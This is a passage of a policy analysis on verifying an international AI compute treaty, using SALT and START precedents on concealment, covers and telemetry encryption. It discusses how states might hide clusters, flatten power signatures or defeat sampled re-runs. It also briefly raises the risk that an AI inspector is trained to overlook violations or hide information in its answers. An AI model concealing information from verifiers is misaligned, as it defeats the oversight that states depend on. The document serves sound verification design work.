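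The SALT agreements needed less disclosure because a missile silo is recognizable from orbit. SALT II's agreed data base recorded the number of weapons in each category. The parties to the INF Treaty exchanged far more detail than earlier agreements had required, according to FAS's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*. START I continued this practice, listing individual facilities and requiring ten categories of notice. An AI agreement needs at least as much disclosure as START I because a data hall can be mistaken for a warehouse.

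Scher and colleagues would require each party to register all its covered chip clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. However, their timetable allows up to two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A government could therefore miss the 120-day deadline for a university's small cluster without hiding anything. The agreement should let parties correct such omissions without penalty if they report them before anyone else does, at least during the first two years.

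A party that wants a secret cluster will leave it off the register. If the party does not disguise the building, a satellite may find it, and the missing entry is then a breach. Disguising the building also breaches the concealment clause, which gives the other parties a second violation to detect.

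## Exempting usual practices and existing facilities

The usual-practice exemption in the SALT agreements let both sides keep building submarines under roofs and assembling missiles indoors. The Department of State (1972) explained in a letter to President Nixon that the treaty "expressly permits continuation" of current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices.

The exemption did little harm to verification because a finished weapon usually had to come outside. A covered shipyard, for example, could delay the counting of a submarine's launchers but not prevent it. Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner on the SCC from 1973 to 1976, explained in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the launchers began to count when the submarine left port for sea trials.

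A data center, by contrast, is most visible to satellites before its roof goes on, and its chips never have to leave the building once installed. If an agreement exempts the practice of covering sites during construction, the other parties may permanently lose their best view of a covered site.

### Soviet covers and American complaints

The covered submarine yards that had worried the American delegation in 1972 continued to draw complaints. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) repeated charges that the Soviets had put canvas and planking over large parts of the submarine yard at Severomorsk, on the Kola Peninsula. The Soviet government replied that covering work areas had been standard practice long before SALT I. Heritage, a critic of the agreements, concluded that the exemption "virtually invites circumvention". It wanted the side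 that covers something to prove it is hiding only permitted work.

The State Department took a milder view in a July 1979 compliance report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing. The report describes a substantial increase in Soviet concealment around strategic weapons during 1974. The concealment had not prevented the United States from verifying compliance, but officials worried that it might if it kept growing. They raised the matter with the Soviets and concluded in early 1975 that it had stopped growing. The report does not say that the Soviets removed the covers. The United States had complained about growth since 1972, and it dropped the matter when the growth stopped, although concealment apparently remained above its earlier level.

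Minutes of the National Security Council (1975) suggest why officials did not press harder. At the March 5 meeting, Carl Duckett of the CIA told President Ford that the Soviets had used similar nets before SALT I, so they could argue that they were not changing their practices. When Ford asked whether a cover was itself a violation, CIA Director William Colby said no and called it an ambiguity, since SALT I did not ban the development of mobile missiles. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger thought that deploying missiles under nets would certainly be a violation, but Graybeal pointed out that all the nets so far had been at test ranges.

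In early 1977, American analysts saw a large net over a test silo that the Soviets were converting. Washington objected that the net could hide an increase in the silo's dimensions, which SALT I limited. Conversion was one of the four exempt practices, but the State Department's account does not mention the Soviets relying on the exemption. The Soviets maintained that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, but later removed the net. The Heritage Foundation suspected that they had finished the tests they wanted to hide.

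### The shelters over Minuteman silos

The Soviet complaint about American shelters was better founded. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it was the only real and legitimate concern of the five the Soviets had raised.

From 1962 to 1972, American crews working on silos for Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep out the weather. In 1973, while modernizing the silos and hardening them against attack, they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve of these larger shelters stood over silos at any time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather.

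The Soviets argued that the shelters could count as deliberate concealment and should be removed. The Americans answered that the shelters were there only because of the weather. Both arguments were reasonable under the exemption, because sheltering silos was a current practice in 1972 but using shelters of this size was not.

In early 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union confirmed that neither should use silo shelters that impede verification, and the United States reduced the size of its shelters by almost 50 percent. At about 1,400 square feet, they were still twice the size of the largest ones used before 1973. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still hindered their monitoring, and the Americans replied that they had done enough.

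SALT II, then under negotiation, would set a separate limit on launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, so each side needed to know which silos held them. In November 1978 the Soviets complained that the shelters made it harder to distinguish silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the multiple-warhead Minuteman III. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, about six years after introducing the large ones. When parties add a new limit, a cover that did little harm under the old one can become a serious problem.

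SALT II's Third Common Understanding, which FAS reproduces, banned covering a missile silo with any shelter that impedes verification. This rule applied "in addition to" the ordinary ban on concealment. The usual-practice exemption qualified only the ordinary ban, so neither side could defend a silo shelter as usual practice. The accuser also did not have to prove intent. The Understanding did not mention submarine yards, so the exemption still covered them.

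Later negotiators largely dropped the word "current" and defined the exemption by place and purpose. The INF Treaty, for example, allowed covers, including weather shelters, within a missile deployment area for normal training, maintenance and operations. This was safer than it would have been in 1972 because the treaty also provided for on-site inspections.

### What a baseline has to record

SALT I exempted current practices without listing them or recording the size of any cover. Graybeal defended this kind of general wording before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, arguing that very specific limits encourage the other side to design around them, while general language leaves more room to challenge that side's conduct. This is a good reason to keep the ban itself general, but a weaker argument for a general exemption, because Moscow could defend its nets using the same vague wording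 that let Washington question them.

Without an agreed list of existing facilities, parties can later dispute which ones are exempt, as happened under the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed the parties to keep test equipment at "current" test ranges. Before signing, the Americans gave the Soviets a list of ranges that did not include the Kamchatka Peninsula, and the Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected it. In October 1975, a new Soviet missile-defense radar appeared on Kamchatka. The Soviets said that a range had already existed there when they signed, and an older radar at the site supported their claim. The United States eventually accepted Kamchatka as a test range. SALT II avoided this problem for long-range missiles by naming each side's current test ranges in the text.

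A baseline also needs the right measure. The parties to the SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) understood that the dimensions of a missile silo could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, but they did not specify whether this meant width, depth or both. Making a silo 15 percent wider increases its volume by 32 percent, while making it 15 percent wider and deeper increases it by 52 percent. SALT II capped the growth in volume at 32 percent, measured from May 26, 1972, or from the date the silo became operational if that was later.

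Even a precise limit on silos did not limit the size of the missiles inside. According to the Heritage Foundation, the Soviets replaced the 69-cubic-meter SS-11 with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic meters. Kissinger told the National Security Council that the Soviets had made better use of the existing space. A data center's owner can similarly add computing capacity in the existing space by installing newer chips, so a baseline for AI should record computing capacity as well as floor area and power.

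### Ordinary habits of the data center industry

Data center owners have many ordinary reasons for secrecy. They enclose their equipment, buy land through subsidiaries, rent space to several tenants and require builders and utilities to sign confidentiality agreements. The table compares a broad exemption for usual industry practices with MIRI's drafts, which have no exemption.

| Habit | Broad exemption | No exemption, as in MIRI's drafts |
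|---|---|---|
| Walls and roof around the chips | Allowed | Open to challenge as deliberate concealment |
| Roof or screen over cooling equipment | Allowed if other owners do the same | A breach if the aim is to impede monitoring |
| Ownership through a subsidiary | Allowed, even if it misleads other parties | No breach of the satellite clause, but may break the separate rule against concealing chips |
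| Several tenants in one building | Allowed, even if nobody reports whose chips are inside | No breach in itself |
| Confidentiality contracts | Allowed, and a possible excuse for withholding data | No breach in itself, but no excuse for an incomplete declaration |

A broad exemption would protect most of the methods a government might use to hide a large cluster. The government could put the cluster in a rented hall, hold it through a subsidiary, cover the chillers, and truthfully say that commercial operators do all of this. Under MIRI's drafts, most of these practices would probably not be breaches, but the parties would have to argue about them case by case.

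Drafters can avoid many of these arguments by treating the computing hall separately from its surroundings. An agreement can permanently permit walls and roofs at declared sites, because every hall needs them and analysts do not expect to see through them. Covers over cooling equipment and substations hide more useful evidence, so they should get a narrower exemption. Confidentiality contracts and subsidiaries should not need an exemption if the agreement states that they do not excuse a missing declaration. Shielding that protects model weights from theft raises different problems and needs its own rule.

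### Four ways to limit the exemption

The simplest approach, often called grandfathering, is to exempt facilities or practices that existed before a fixed date. However, a date in the future gives owners time to put up covers before the rule applies. The parties to SALT I reduced this danger by agreeing to observe the agreements from the day they signed them, more than four months before they entered into force. SALT II used a past date in one case, giving special treatment to certain aircraft that had tested long-range cruise missiles before March 7, 1979, three months before the signing. An AI agreement could choose a date before its negotiators began to discuss covers.

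A fixed date becomes less suitable as the industry changes, since a new cooling system, for example, might need a kind of enclosure that nobody used at the baseline date. A rolling standard would solve this by exempting whatever is normal in the industry at the time of the complaint. But a few companies build most of the largest sites, so a government with enough influence over its own companies could make a cover normal by telling them all to install it. Under such a standard, the large Minuteman shelters might have become a usual practice after a year or two.

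Registration ties the exemption to a particular cover at a particular site. SALT II did something similar with old American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, whose condition the Soviets had questioned in 1975. The treaty text at FAS lists 177 of these launchers, describes them as partially dismantled and exempts them from its limits. For data centers, each party could register a cover's size and purpose, and other parties could compare the entry with satellite images. The host would have to reveal more about its sites, but a secret site would get no exemption. However, a party might register covers it had not built so that it could use them later.

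An exemption can also expire. SALT II allowed tests of the aircraft from before March 1979 to continue for only six months after the treaty entered into force, unless the aircraft had received visible features that distinguished them from similar aircraft. Six months would be too short for a data center owner who had to redesign a cooling plant. A longer period would let owners make the change during a planned renovation, but each deadline would create pressure for an extension.

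### A half-built site that doubles in power

Suppose a company has put up the steel frame of a hall that will use 100 megawatts by the baseline date. It plans to build a solid roof over the cooling equipment to reduce noise for the neighbors, but it has not started building the roof. Two years later the company adds a second hall with a similar roof over its cooling equipment, doubling the site's power to 200 megawatts.

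The Cold War agreements treated unfinished projects differently. The SALT I Interim Agreement let the parties complete land-based missile launchers under active construction when it was signed. The ABM Treaty was stricter about missile defenses. According to the Department of State, it allowed the unfinished American complex at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but not the one at Malmstrom, Montana, where work had also begun. SALT II required launchers for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles to look different, but exempted construction and conversion programs already under way when it was signed.

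The word "programs" would be risky in an AI agreement because the company could say that both halls belonged to one program, particularly if an early site plan showed room for the second. Exempting only buildings under active construction would cover the first hall and its cooling roof but not the second hall.

| Exemption | First cooling roof | Second cooling roof |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Exempt if the text covers unfinished buildings | Not exempt, unless repeating an old design counts as a current practice |
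| Rolling industry standard | Exempt if such roofs are common | Exempt if such roofs are common by then |
| Registration | Exempt if the party registers the plans | Needs a new entry |
| Fixed date with a five-year expiry | Exempt for five years | Same as for a fixed date, but for no more than the remaining three years |

Power use alone would understate the growth in the site's computing capacity. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the first hall could run about 77,000 H100s. If performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year, the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a second hall built two years later would have the computing capacity of about 197,000 H100s. The site would use twice as much power but have about 3.6 times as much computing capacity. The company could also replace the chips in the first hall, which would multiply that hall's capacity by about 2.6 without changing its power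 use or appearance from above.

A combination of a fixed date, registration and expiry handles this site best. An illustrative clause might read:

> (1) The finished walls and roof of a declared data center's computing halls are not concealment measures. (2) A Party may keep any other cover that existed on [date], or that was in the plans for a building then under active construction, if it registers the cover's location, size and purpose within 120 days of this Agreement's entry into force. (3) This exemption lasts five years. It ends earlier if the cover exceeds its registered size, or if the site's power or computing capacity rises more than 20 percent above the registered figure, unless the Party has first offered another way to check what the cover hides. (4) No exemption excuses a missing or false declaration.

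The company could build its first cooling roof under paragraph 2 if the plans predated the baseline. Before the second hall began operating, the government would have to offer the other parties something, such as an open display or cooling records, in return for keeping the first roof. The second roof would not be exempt, but it would not automatically be a breach either. The ordinary concealment clause would apply in judging whether the company had built it to hide something and whether the government had to explain it.

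The five years and the 20 percent are guesses that negotiators would need to test against real sites. The limit on computing capacity is stricter than it looks, because if chips improve by a factor of 1.6 a year, replacing all of a hall's chips with ones five months newer would use up the 20 percent. Negotiators who want to let owners replace chips routinely could set a higher limit for computing capacity than for power, but this would allow more growth in the same building.

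## Encrypted workloads and the SALT II telemetry dispute

An AI agreement has to settle whether encryption counts as concealment, because AI developers encrypt much of what is valuable in a data center. The closest precedent is the American-Soviet dispute over missile telemetry, which began in the 1970s. SALT II had a rule for encryption separate from its rule for physical concealment, such as roofs and nets that hide objects from cameras. The dispute ended only when START I replaced the encryption rule with a nearly opposite one.

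### What telemetry revealed about a missile

A missile under test radios its readings to the ground on 40 to 60 channels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984). The readings include speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and the moments when warheads separate. The launching country's engineers need them to assess the flight. Foreign ground stations, ships and aircraft could record the same signals, and their analysts could combine channels to work out details that photographs don't show.

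Throw-weight, the total load a missile can deliver, is an example. An engine's thrust equals the rate at which it burns fuel times the speed of its exhaust. Dividing thrust by acceleration gives the missile's mass at that moment. Suppose the last stage burns 100 kilograms of fuel a second, the exhaust leaves at 3,000 meters a second, and the missile's accelerometer reads 60 meters per second squared just before the fuel runs out. The mass is 100 × 3,000 ÷ 60, or 5,000 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 1,500 kilograms, the throw-weight is 3,500 kilograms.

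An analyst who loses the fuel reading has to guess it. A guess 10 percent too high adds 500 kilograms to the estimated mass and about 14 percent to the estimated throw-weight. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) reports an American official's warning that without fuel-flow data it would be hard to determine a missile's range, launch-weight or throw-weight.

Errors of this size mattered because of two SALT II rules on missile design. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of light intercontinental missile, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5 percent. If a missile of an existing type carried a single warhead, that warhead had to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that the missile's owner could not quickly add more. Most of the treaty's other limits capped the numbers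 of launchers and warheads, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that the United States could verify most of the significant provisions without telemetry.

### The compromise in SALT II

For several years under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, American negotiators had instructions not to mention telemetry, because doing so might reveal what American stations could intercept. A Soviet negotiator finally brought it up, according to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

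Accounts differ on how strict a limit on encryption the United States then sought. Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the delegation, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the American position had been no encryption at all. The Washington Post reported that the United States never proposed a complete ban, mainly because its negotiators thought Moscow would refuse. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the CIA and other intelligence agencies pressed for a complete ban, but the Carter administration decided against seeking one, which would also have restricted American tests. The United States had itself encrypted data from some shorter-range missiles and one single-warhead intercontinental missile.

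The question became urgent after the Soviet Union flew SS-18 missiles with heavily encrypted telemetry on July 29 and December 21, 1978. For the first time, the encrypted data included measurements that would have helped the United States determine throw-weight. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance raised the July test with Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko on December 23, and reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that Gromyko "did not contradict" his statement that such encryption would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Silence in a private meeting is weak evidence of agreement, and the Soviets never directly acknowledged that a repeat would violate the treaty.

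The result was the Second Common Understanding to Article XV, which FAS reproduces. It lets each party choose how to transmit telemetry, "including its encryption", but prohibits "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever the denial impedes verification of compliance. The parties could therefore encrypt data on a missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit, but not data needed to calculate throw-weight. The text did not specify which telemetry channels belonged to each group. According to the American government's account, the Soviets said at the Vienna summit in June 1979 that neither side could encrypt information involving "parameters covered by the Treaty". The staff report that accompanied the treaty still found no agreed criteria for deciding when a denial of data would impede verification.

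### Two circular arguments

Rowny called the arrangement a "Catch 22". He said the Soviets promised not to encrypt information that the agreement covered, then resisted including what Washington wanted to monitor. This criticism was too sweeping, since SALT II did limit throw-weight and launch-weight. But it identified a real weakness, because a rule that protects only data relevant to a limit gives each side a reason to oppose new limits or to read existing ones narrowly.

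To support a complaint that Soviet encryption impeded verification, the United States had to identify the data it was missing. Doing so could reveal to the Soviets which signals American stations received, how analysts used them, and what the analysts could not find out by other means. If the United States withheld these details, the Soviets could answer that the charge was unproven.

Some negotiators were comfortable with the ambiguity. Paul Warnke, who led the American delegation for part of the talks, was confident that the United States would quickly notice if the Soviets encrypted important data and could raise the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The United States did notice, but the SCC could not resolve its complaint because the two sides had never agreed on what the complaining party had to prove.

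### The charges against the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union sharply increased its encryption of missile telemetry around 1981. It encrypted telemetry from tests of two new land-based missiles, the SS-24 and SS-25, and of the submarine-launched SS-N-20. The actual share encrypted was classified, and published estimates varied widely. The Federation of American Scientists cited reports of between 30 and 98 percent, while a list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record gave 95 to 100 percent and also listed a follow-on to the SS-18 among the missiles involved.

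The timing suggests that the clause depended on the two sides' commitment to the treaty as a whole. In 1981 the United States made clear that it would not ratify SALT II but would not undercut it if the Soviets also showed restraint. Ralph Earle, who had succeeded Warnke as chief negotiator, told the Post that in his "subjective view" this was why the Soviets encrypted more. The Reagan administration reportedly hesitated for months to complain because it feared legitimizing a treaty it disliked, and it raised encryption in the SCC only in 1983.

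In January 1984 the United States announced a formal finding on Soviet encryption. The fact sheet at the Reagan Library (1984) distinguishes two periods. Until 1981, both governments had a legal duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed, so the United States judged that Soviet encryption in that period violated a legal obligation. From 1981, it judged that the encryption violated only a political commitment. President Reagan repeated the finding in his February 1985 report, also at the Reagan Library (1985). In May 1986 he announced that the United States would stop observing SALT II, giving the general pattern of Soviet violations as his main reason. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from early 1987, he described the encryption of Soviet missile telemetry as "almost total".

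The Soviets maintained that SALT II permitted their encryption. *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* (Gertz, 1985) described a secret American report on the exchanges in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). A Soviet commissioner denied concealing data on an SS-25 test, added that neither side had strict obligations under an unratified treaty, and asked the Americans to specify what they could not pick up. The Americans refused because the answer would have revealed the limits of their equipment.

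The Federation of American Scientists heard a slightly different version from officials, in which Moscow offered to discuss the subject if Washington would name the channels it needed, and Washington replied that Moscow already knew. Listing the data needed to verify a throw-weight limit takes only textbook physics, whereas a list of the signals a station fails to receive is an intelligence secret. Because the treaty never required the first list, the Americans could not supply it during a dispute without seeming to disclose the second as well.

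The Soviets said the SS-25 was a modernized version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s, which would have made it lawful under SALT II. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. Readable telemetry from both missiles could have narrowed this disagreement. The United States based its finding that the SS-25's warhead was too light for its throw-weight on the one test for which data were available.

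In March 1984 the Federation concluded that the United States was "probably justified" in charging a violation, but that the clause was too ambiguous to settle the matter. It also considered the military stakes small, since radars, satellites, ships and planes followed the same tests. The secret report that Gertz described disputes this, stating that no alternative sources were normally available for the new missiles. Both parties had an interest in the outcome, since the Federation wanted to save the treaties and the administration was building a case against Soviet compliance. They disagreed less than it seems, because the Federation accepted that telemetry was important for determining throw-weight precisely, but did not think that cheating on throw-weight would gain the Soviets much.

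The Federation recommended that Washington name the channels it needed. It argued that naming them would reveal little more if the Soviets were already blocking them. The argument was reasonable, though a list might still have shown the Soviets which other channels they could block without complaint. The Federation favored banning telemetry encryption altogether in a future treaty.

### How START I reversed the rule

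START I adopted most of that advice in 1991. It prohibited encryption, with narrow exceptions, rather than permitting it unless it impeded verification. It also prohibited other ways of denying access to the data, such as jamming, narrow beams that only the launching side could receive, and capsules that carried recordings back to the ground. American officials had worried about such capsules since at least 1979, when Robinson reported that the Soviets were developing a parachute-borne "tape bucket" that SALT II did not specifically prohibit.

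The treaty then required each side to hand over its own recordings. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a US government document, explains the procedure. Within 50 days of a flight test, the testing party had to supply tapes of all the telemetry the missile had broadcast. It also had to supply the information needed to decode most of it, and a profile of the missile's acceleration from which the other side could estimate throw-weight. If tapes were incomplete or unreadable, the recipient had 45 days to object, and the sender then had 30 days to explain or replace them.

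This ended the circular argument over methods, because when one party has to supply everything, the other does not have to reveal which channel it cares about. The data also had a clear purpose. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the treaty capped each side's total throw-weight at 3,600 metric tons.

Three details of the protocol are useful for AI:

- The parties had no duty to install any particular sensor on a missile, so a party could have tried to avoid disclosure by measuring less. But it still had to provide an acceleration profile, using engineering estimates if necessary.
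- The missile had to broadcast its data as well as record them. The other side could compare the tape with its own interception and detect a forgery.
- The exceptions were specific. A party could encrypt up to two tests a year of one existing type of missile, and only data from the front section after it had separated. Warheads could record data in capsules while hot gas blocked their radio signals during reentry.

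### How New START narrowed the exchange

New START had no throw-weight limit, so the parties no longer needed telemetry to verify a central provision. They still exchanged some, mainly to promote openness. Each party provided telemetry from the same number of launches, up to five a year, and chose which of its own launches to share.

Under the telemetry annex, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, a party could not encrypt telemetry or deny access to it on a launch it was considering for exchange. On every other launch, it could use any method of denial. The annex excluded data from warheads. The two governments agreed to share data on only one launch each from 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange*. A critic writing for The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, predicted that Russia would share data from aging missiles and encrypt the tests of new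 ones, which the rules would have allowed.

Letting the host select the sample was a tolerable weakness in New START because inspectors could count warheads directly. In an agreement that relied on the shared data to verify a limit, the host could use that choice to withhold evidence of a violation.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

Encrypting telemetry took away information that national technical means (NTM) had been collecting by radio. An AI cluster does not broadcast its work, so turning off encryption would not let satellites collect any more information about it. Traffic between data centers leaves the building, but usually through fiber-optic cables, and someone would have to tap them to read it.

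The SALT II formula would therefore work badly for AI workloads. Read narrowly, it would prohibit nothing, because encryption hides nothing that NTM could otherwise observe, but a broad reading would prohibit nearly all encryption in data centers, because unencrypted data would always help verify something.

Encryption also serves a different purpose in data centers than it did in missile tests. Few people outside the Soviet missile program had a use for its telemetry, so foreign governments could reasonably suspect that the encryption was aimed at them. Data center operators encrypt stored files, network traffic and sometimes the memory of a working chip to protect customers' records and to keep thieves from copying model weights. Banks and hospitals that rent computing power often insist on encryption. A general ban like START I's would expose operators and their customers, and "deliberate"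 would be a useless test because every operator encrypts deliberately.

A few physical readings are enough to calculate throw-weight, but compliance with a training limit, or with a rule that models pass certain tests before release, depends on which programs the chips run. Requiring the host to disclose everything, as START I did for telemetry, would remove all doubt but would also reveal the weights, training data and code.

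A cluster's power use is one signal that does resemble telemetry. During a large training run, it rises and falls as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and a sensor outside the building might detect the pattern. An owner can flatten the pattern with batteries or by giving idle chips meaningless work. Some owners do this even when they have nothing to hide, because sudden swings strain the electricity grid. An agreement that relies on power readings should therefore require owners to report both methods, so that the parties don't have to argue about whether an owner meant to conceal something.

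### Naming the data in advance

The telemetry dispute shows that parties to an AI agreement need to agree on the required data before anyone has to complain that it is missing. They should base the list on the agreement's limits, not on what intelligence services can already collect, so that asking for an item does not reveal a source. Shih and colleagues similarly propose turning broad goals for AI into concrete claims that a verifier can check.

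| Limit | Data the parties could name | What the data would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a declared cluster | Type, serial number and connections of each chip | Chips that nobody declared |
| FLOP in a training run | Chips used, start and end times, operations performed, fingerprints of the model at intervals | Whether the records are true |
| Release only after testing | Fingerprint of each model in use, test results | Whether the tests measure the danger |

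A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the number, but nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the number. A developer can therefore commit to a particular version of a model by sharing its hash, without revealing the weights.

The list has to require owners to make the records as well as share them. Otherwise an owner could comply by keeping no logs, just as a missile designer could have left out a sensor. The parties also need to set priorities early, because engineers cannot build every kind of check at once. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from Amodo, which is building verification tools, asks governments and companies which claims matter most to verify, since some tools work for only one claim.

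A fixed list will become outdated. Scher and Thiergart use training compute as a proxy for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to set a better limit. If the parties later adopt a different measure, they will need different data.

### Signed records from the chips

Records from a data center cannot be checked against a public broadcast, as the tapes under START I could. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for such a broadcast. The most direct is to have the chips record their own work.

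The manufacturer would place a secret key inside each chip and publish a matching key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. When the chip starts, it confirms that its control software is an approved version, a step called secure boot. At fixed intervals the software records how many operations the chip has performed, along with fingerprints of the program and the model. The chip signs this record with its secret key, and the host passes it to the other parties. They check the signature, match the chip to the register of declared chips and add up the operations. If a registered chip stops sending records, they have a reason to ask questions.

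A valid signature proves that a certain key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the chip measured its work correctly. A state that extracted a key could sign false records, and a manufacturer could build a hidden flaw into the chip. China and the United States would each have to trust chips designed by the other's companies, Nvidia in the American case and Huawei in the Chinese.

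Some of the components are already common, because companies use secure boot to protect their own systems. But in July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed several basic problems as unsolved, including how to check a physical chip against its published design and how to identify a workload that the owner is trying to disguise. Insecure chips might also need replacing. An alternative is to tap the traffic between the chips. Both sides could examine a tap before installation. Engineers could add some versions to existing clusters, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips.

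### Re-running a sample of the work

A second computer can check a record by repeating part of the work. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives the other parties the fingerprint of each copy, along with fingerprints of the training data and code. After receiving the fingerprints, the other parties choose some intervals at random. For each one, the host loads the saved model, data and code into a small cluster that both sides have examined and physically secured. This cluster repeats the training, compares its result with the next saved copy, and releases only whether the two match.

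If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and the parties re-run *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 5 percent of the intervals false, 60 checks give a 95 percent chance. If the run has 10,000 intervals of equal length, those checks repeat only 0.6 percent of the computing. With 1 percent false, 60 checks give only a 45 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent takes about 300. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that 1 percent is 10^23 FLOP, enough for a separate run that MIRI's draft treaty would place under supervision.

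Exact matches are also hard to obtain. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order between runs, and the tiny rounding differences can grow over many steps. The parties must either control the order or accept small discrepancies, which a cheater could try to exploit. Baker and colleagues also call for tests to detect code and data written to pass a partial re-run.

Re-running verifies only the work that the host declared. To look for undeclared work on the same chips, the parties would use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much the cluster could have done, then compare that with the declared total. A small error in the estimate could hide a large training run. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations. If they actually run at 44 percent, they perform another 10^24, as much as the largest training run MIRI's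 draft would allow. To rule out one hidden run of that size a month, the sensors and models would have to be accurate to within a few percentage points. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable speed and power use as an open problem.

Another check, proof of secure erasure, tests for hidden data on a chip. The verifier sends the chip enough random numbers to fill its memory and asks for them back. If the chip returns them all promptly, it had no room to keep anything else. Amodo lists this technique among the supporting tools that some verification schemes need.

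### Proofs that reveal only compliance

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For AI, the host would publish a fingerprint of the model. The parties would then agree on a precise statement, such as "the model with this fingerprint scored below 20 percent on this test". The host's computer would translate each step of the test into equations that hold only if it performed that step correctly, and compress the equations into a short proof. The other parties could check the proof without seeing the model's weights.

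This is the closest match to what SALT II lacked, since the verifier would learn only whether the host complied. It also has some support in China. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

That is correct in principle, but producing a proof takes far more computing than the original task. The extra computing may be acceptable for a short test of a finished model, but not for a whole training run if the overhead is anything like a thousandfold. Proving a run of 10^24 FLOP would then take 10^27 FLOP. A proof also would not reveal a second model that the host did not mention, so the parties would still need to account for the chips.

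A cheaper but less certain alternative is to have an AI system inspect the secret material. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that AI could classify workloads or test models without leaking sensitive data. The two sides would examine the inspecting system together, run it inside a secured cluster and let it report only a verdict. They would still have to trust that neither side had trained it to overlook something or to hide information in its answers.

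None of these methods was ready for verifying a treaty by late 2026. Baker and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that the chip-based and external devices needed substantial further research, without which a determined state could probably get around them. In November 2026, Shih and colleagues still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more testing. Signed records are the closest to practical use, for companies that trust their supplier. Re-running needs jointly secured clusters and better protection against cheating. Zero-knowledge proofs are most promising for small, well-defined claims.

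### A clause on encryption and records

An agreement can fix the legal rule now and phase in the equipment. An illustrative text might read:

> (1) Encrypting data, software or communications is not in itself a concealment measure. (2) Each Party shall ensure that the operators of its declared data centers make the records listed in the Annex, and shall supply those records to the other Parties in readable form every month. (3) Once the Parties have approved the necessary equipment, the other Parties may choose at random which recorded workloads to re-run. (4) A Party that proposes adding data to the Annex shall name the limit the data would help to verify, but need not disclose what it can already observe.

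Paragraph 1 protects ordinary security, and the words "in readable form" prevent a host from using that protection to scramble the records it owes. Paragraph 3 avoids New START's weakness by not letting the host choose the sample. Until the equipment is ready, the records would be little more than signed declarations, and the parties would need inspectors to check them.

Paragraph 4 addresses the American predicament of 1983, but it does not oblige the other side to accept an addition. A host could still refuse to provide data that a new kind of training had made necessary, much as Rowny accused the Soviets of keeping inconvenient subjects out of SALT II. The parties should therefore agree on the first Annex while each can still refuse to sign.

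## Reconciling anti-concealment with protecting model weights

Encryption does not stop every kind of theft, so developers also isolate clusters from outside networks, control who enters the building and shield equipment to keep it from leaking radio signals. Some of these measures hide evidence that other parties to an AI agreement would want. A government may still have good reason to insist on them, because anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. The research organization RAND warned in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief could abuse the model almost without restraint.

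Theft of model weights would also undermine the agreement. A training run of 10^25 FLOP occupies 10,000 H100s for about a month, which other parties have some chance of noticing. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fits in the memory of 25 H100s. Compressing each weight to one byte brings the number below 16, the size above which MIRI's draft treaty regulates clusters. An agreement that made theft easier could therefore spread dangerous models to groups that could not have trained them.

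There is little public evidence of model weight theft. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone had heard from officials and data center operators about one attack in which intruders stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data center. Gladstone did not name the company or say whether the intruders took any weights.

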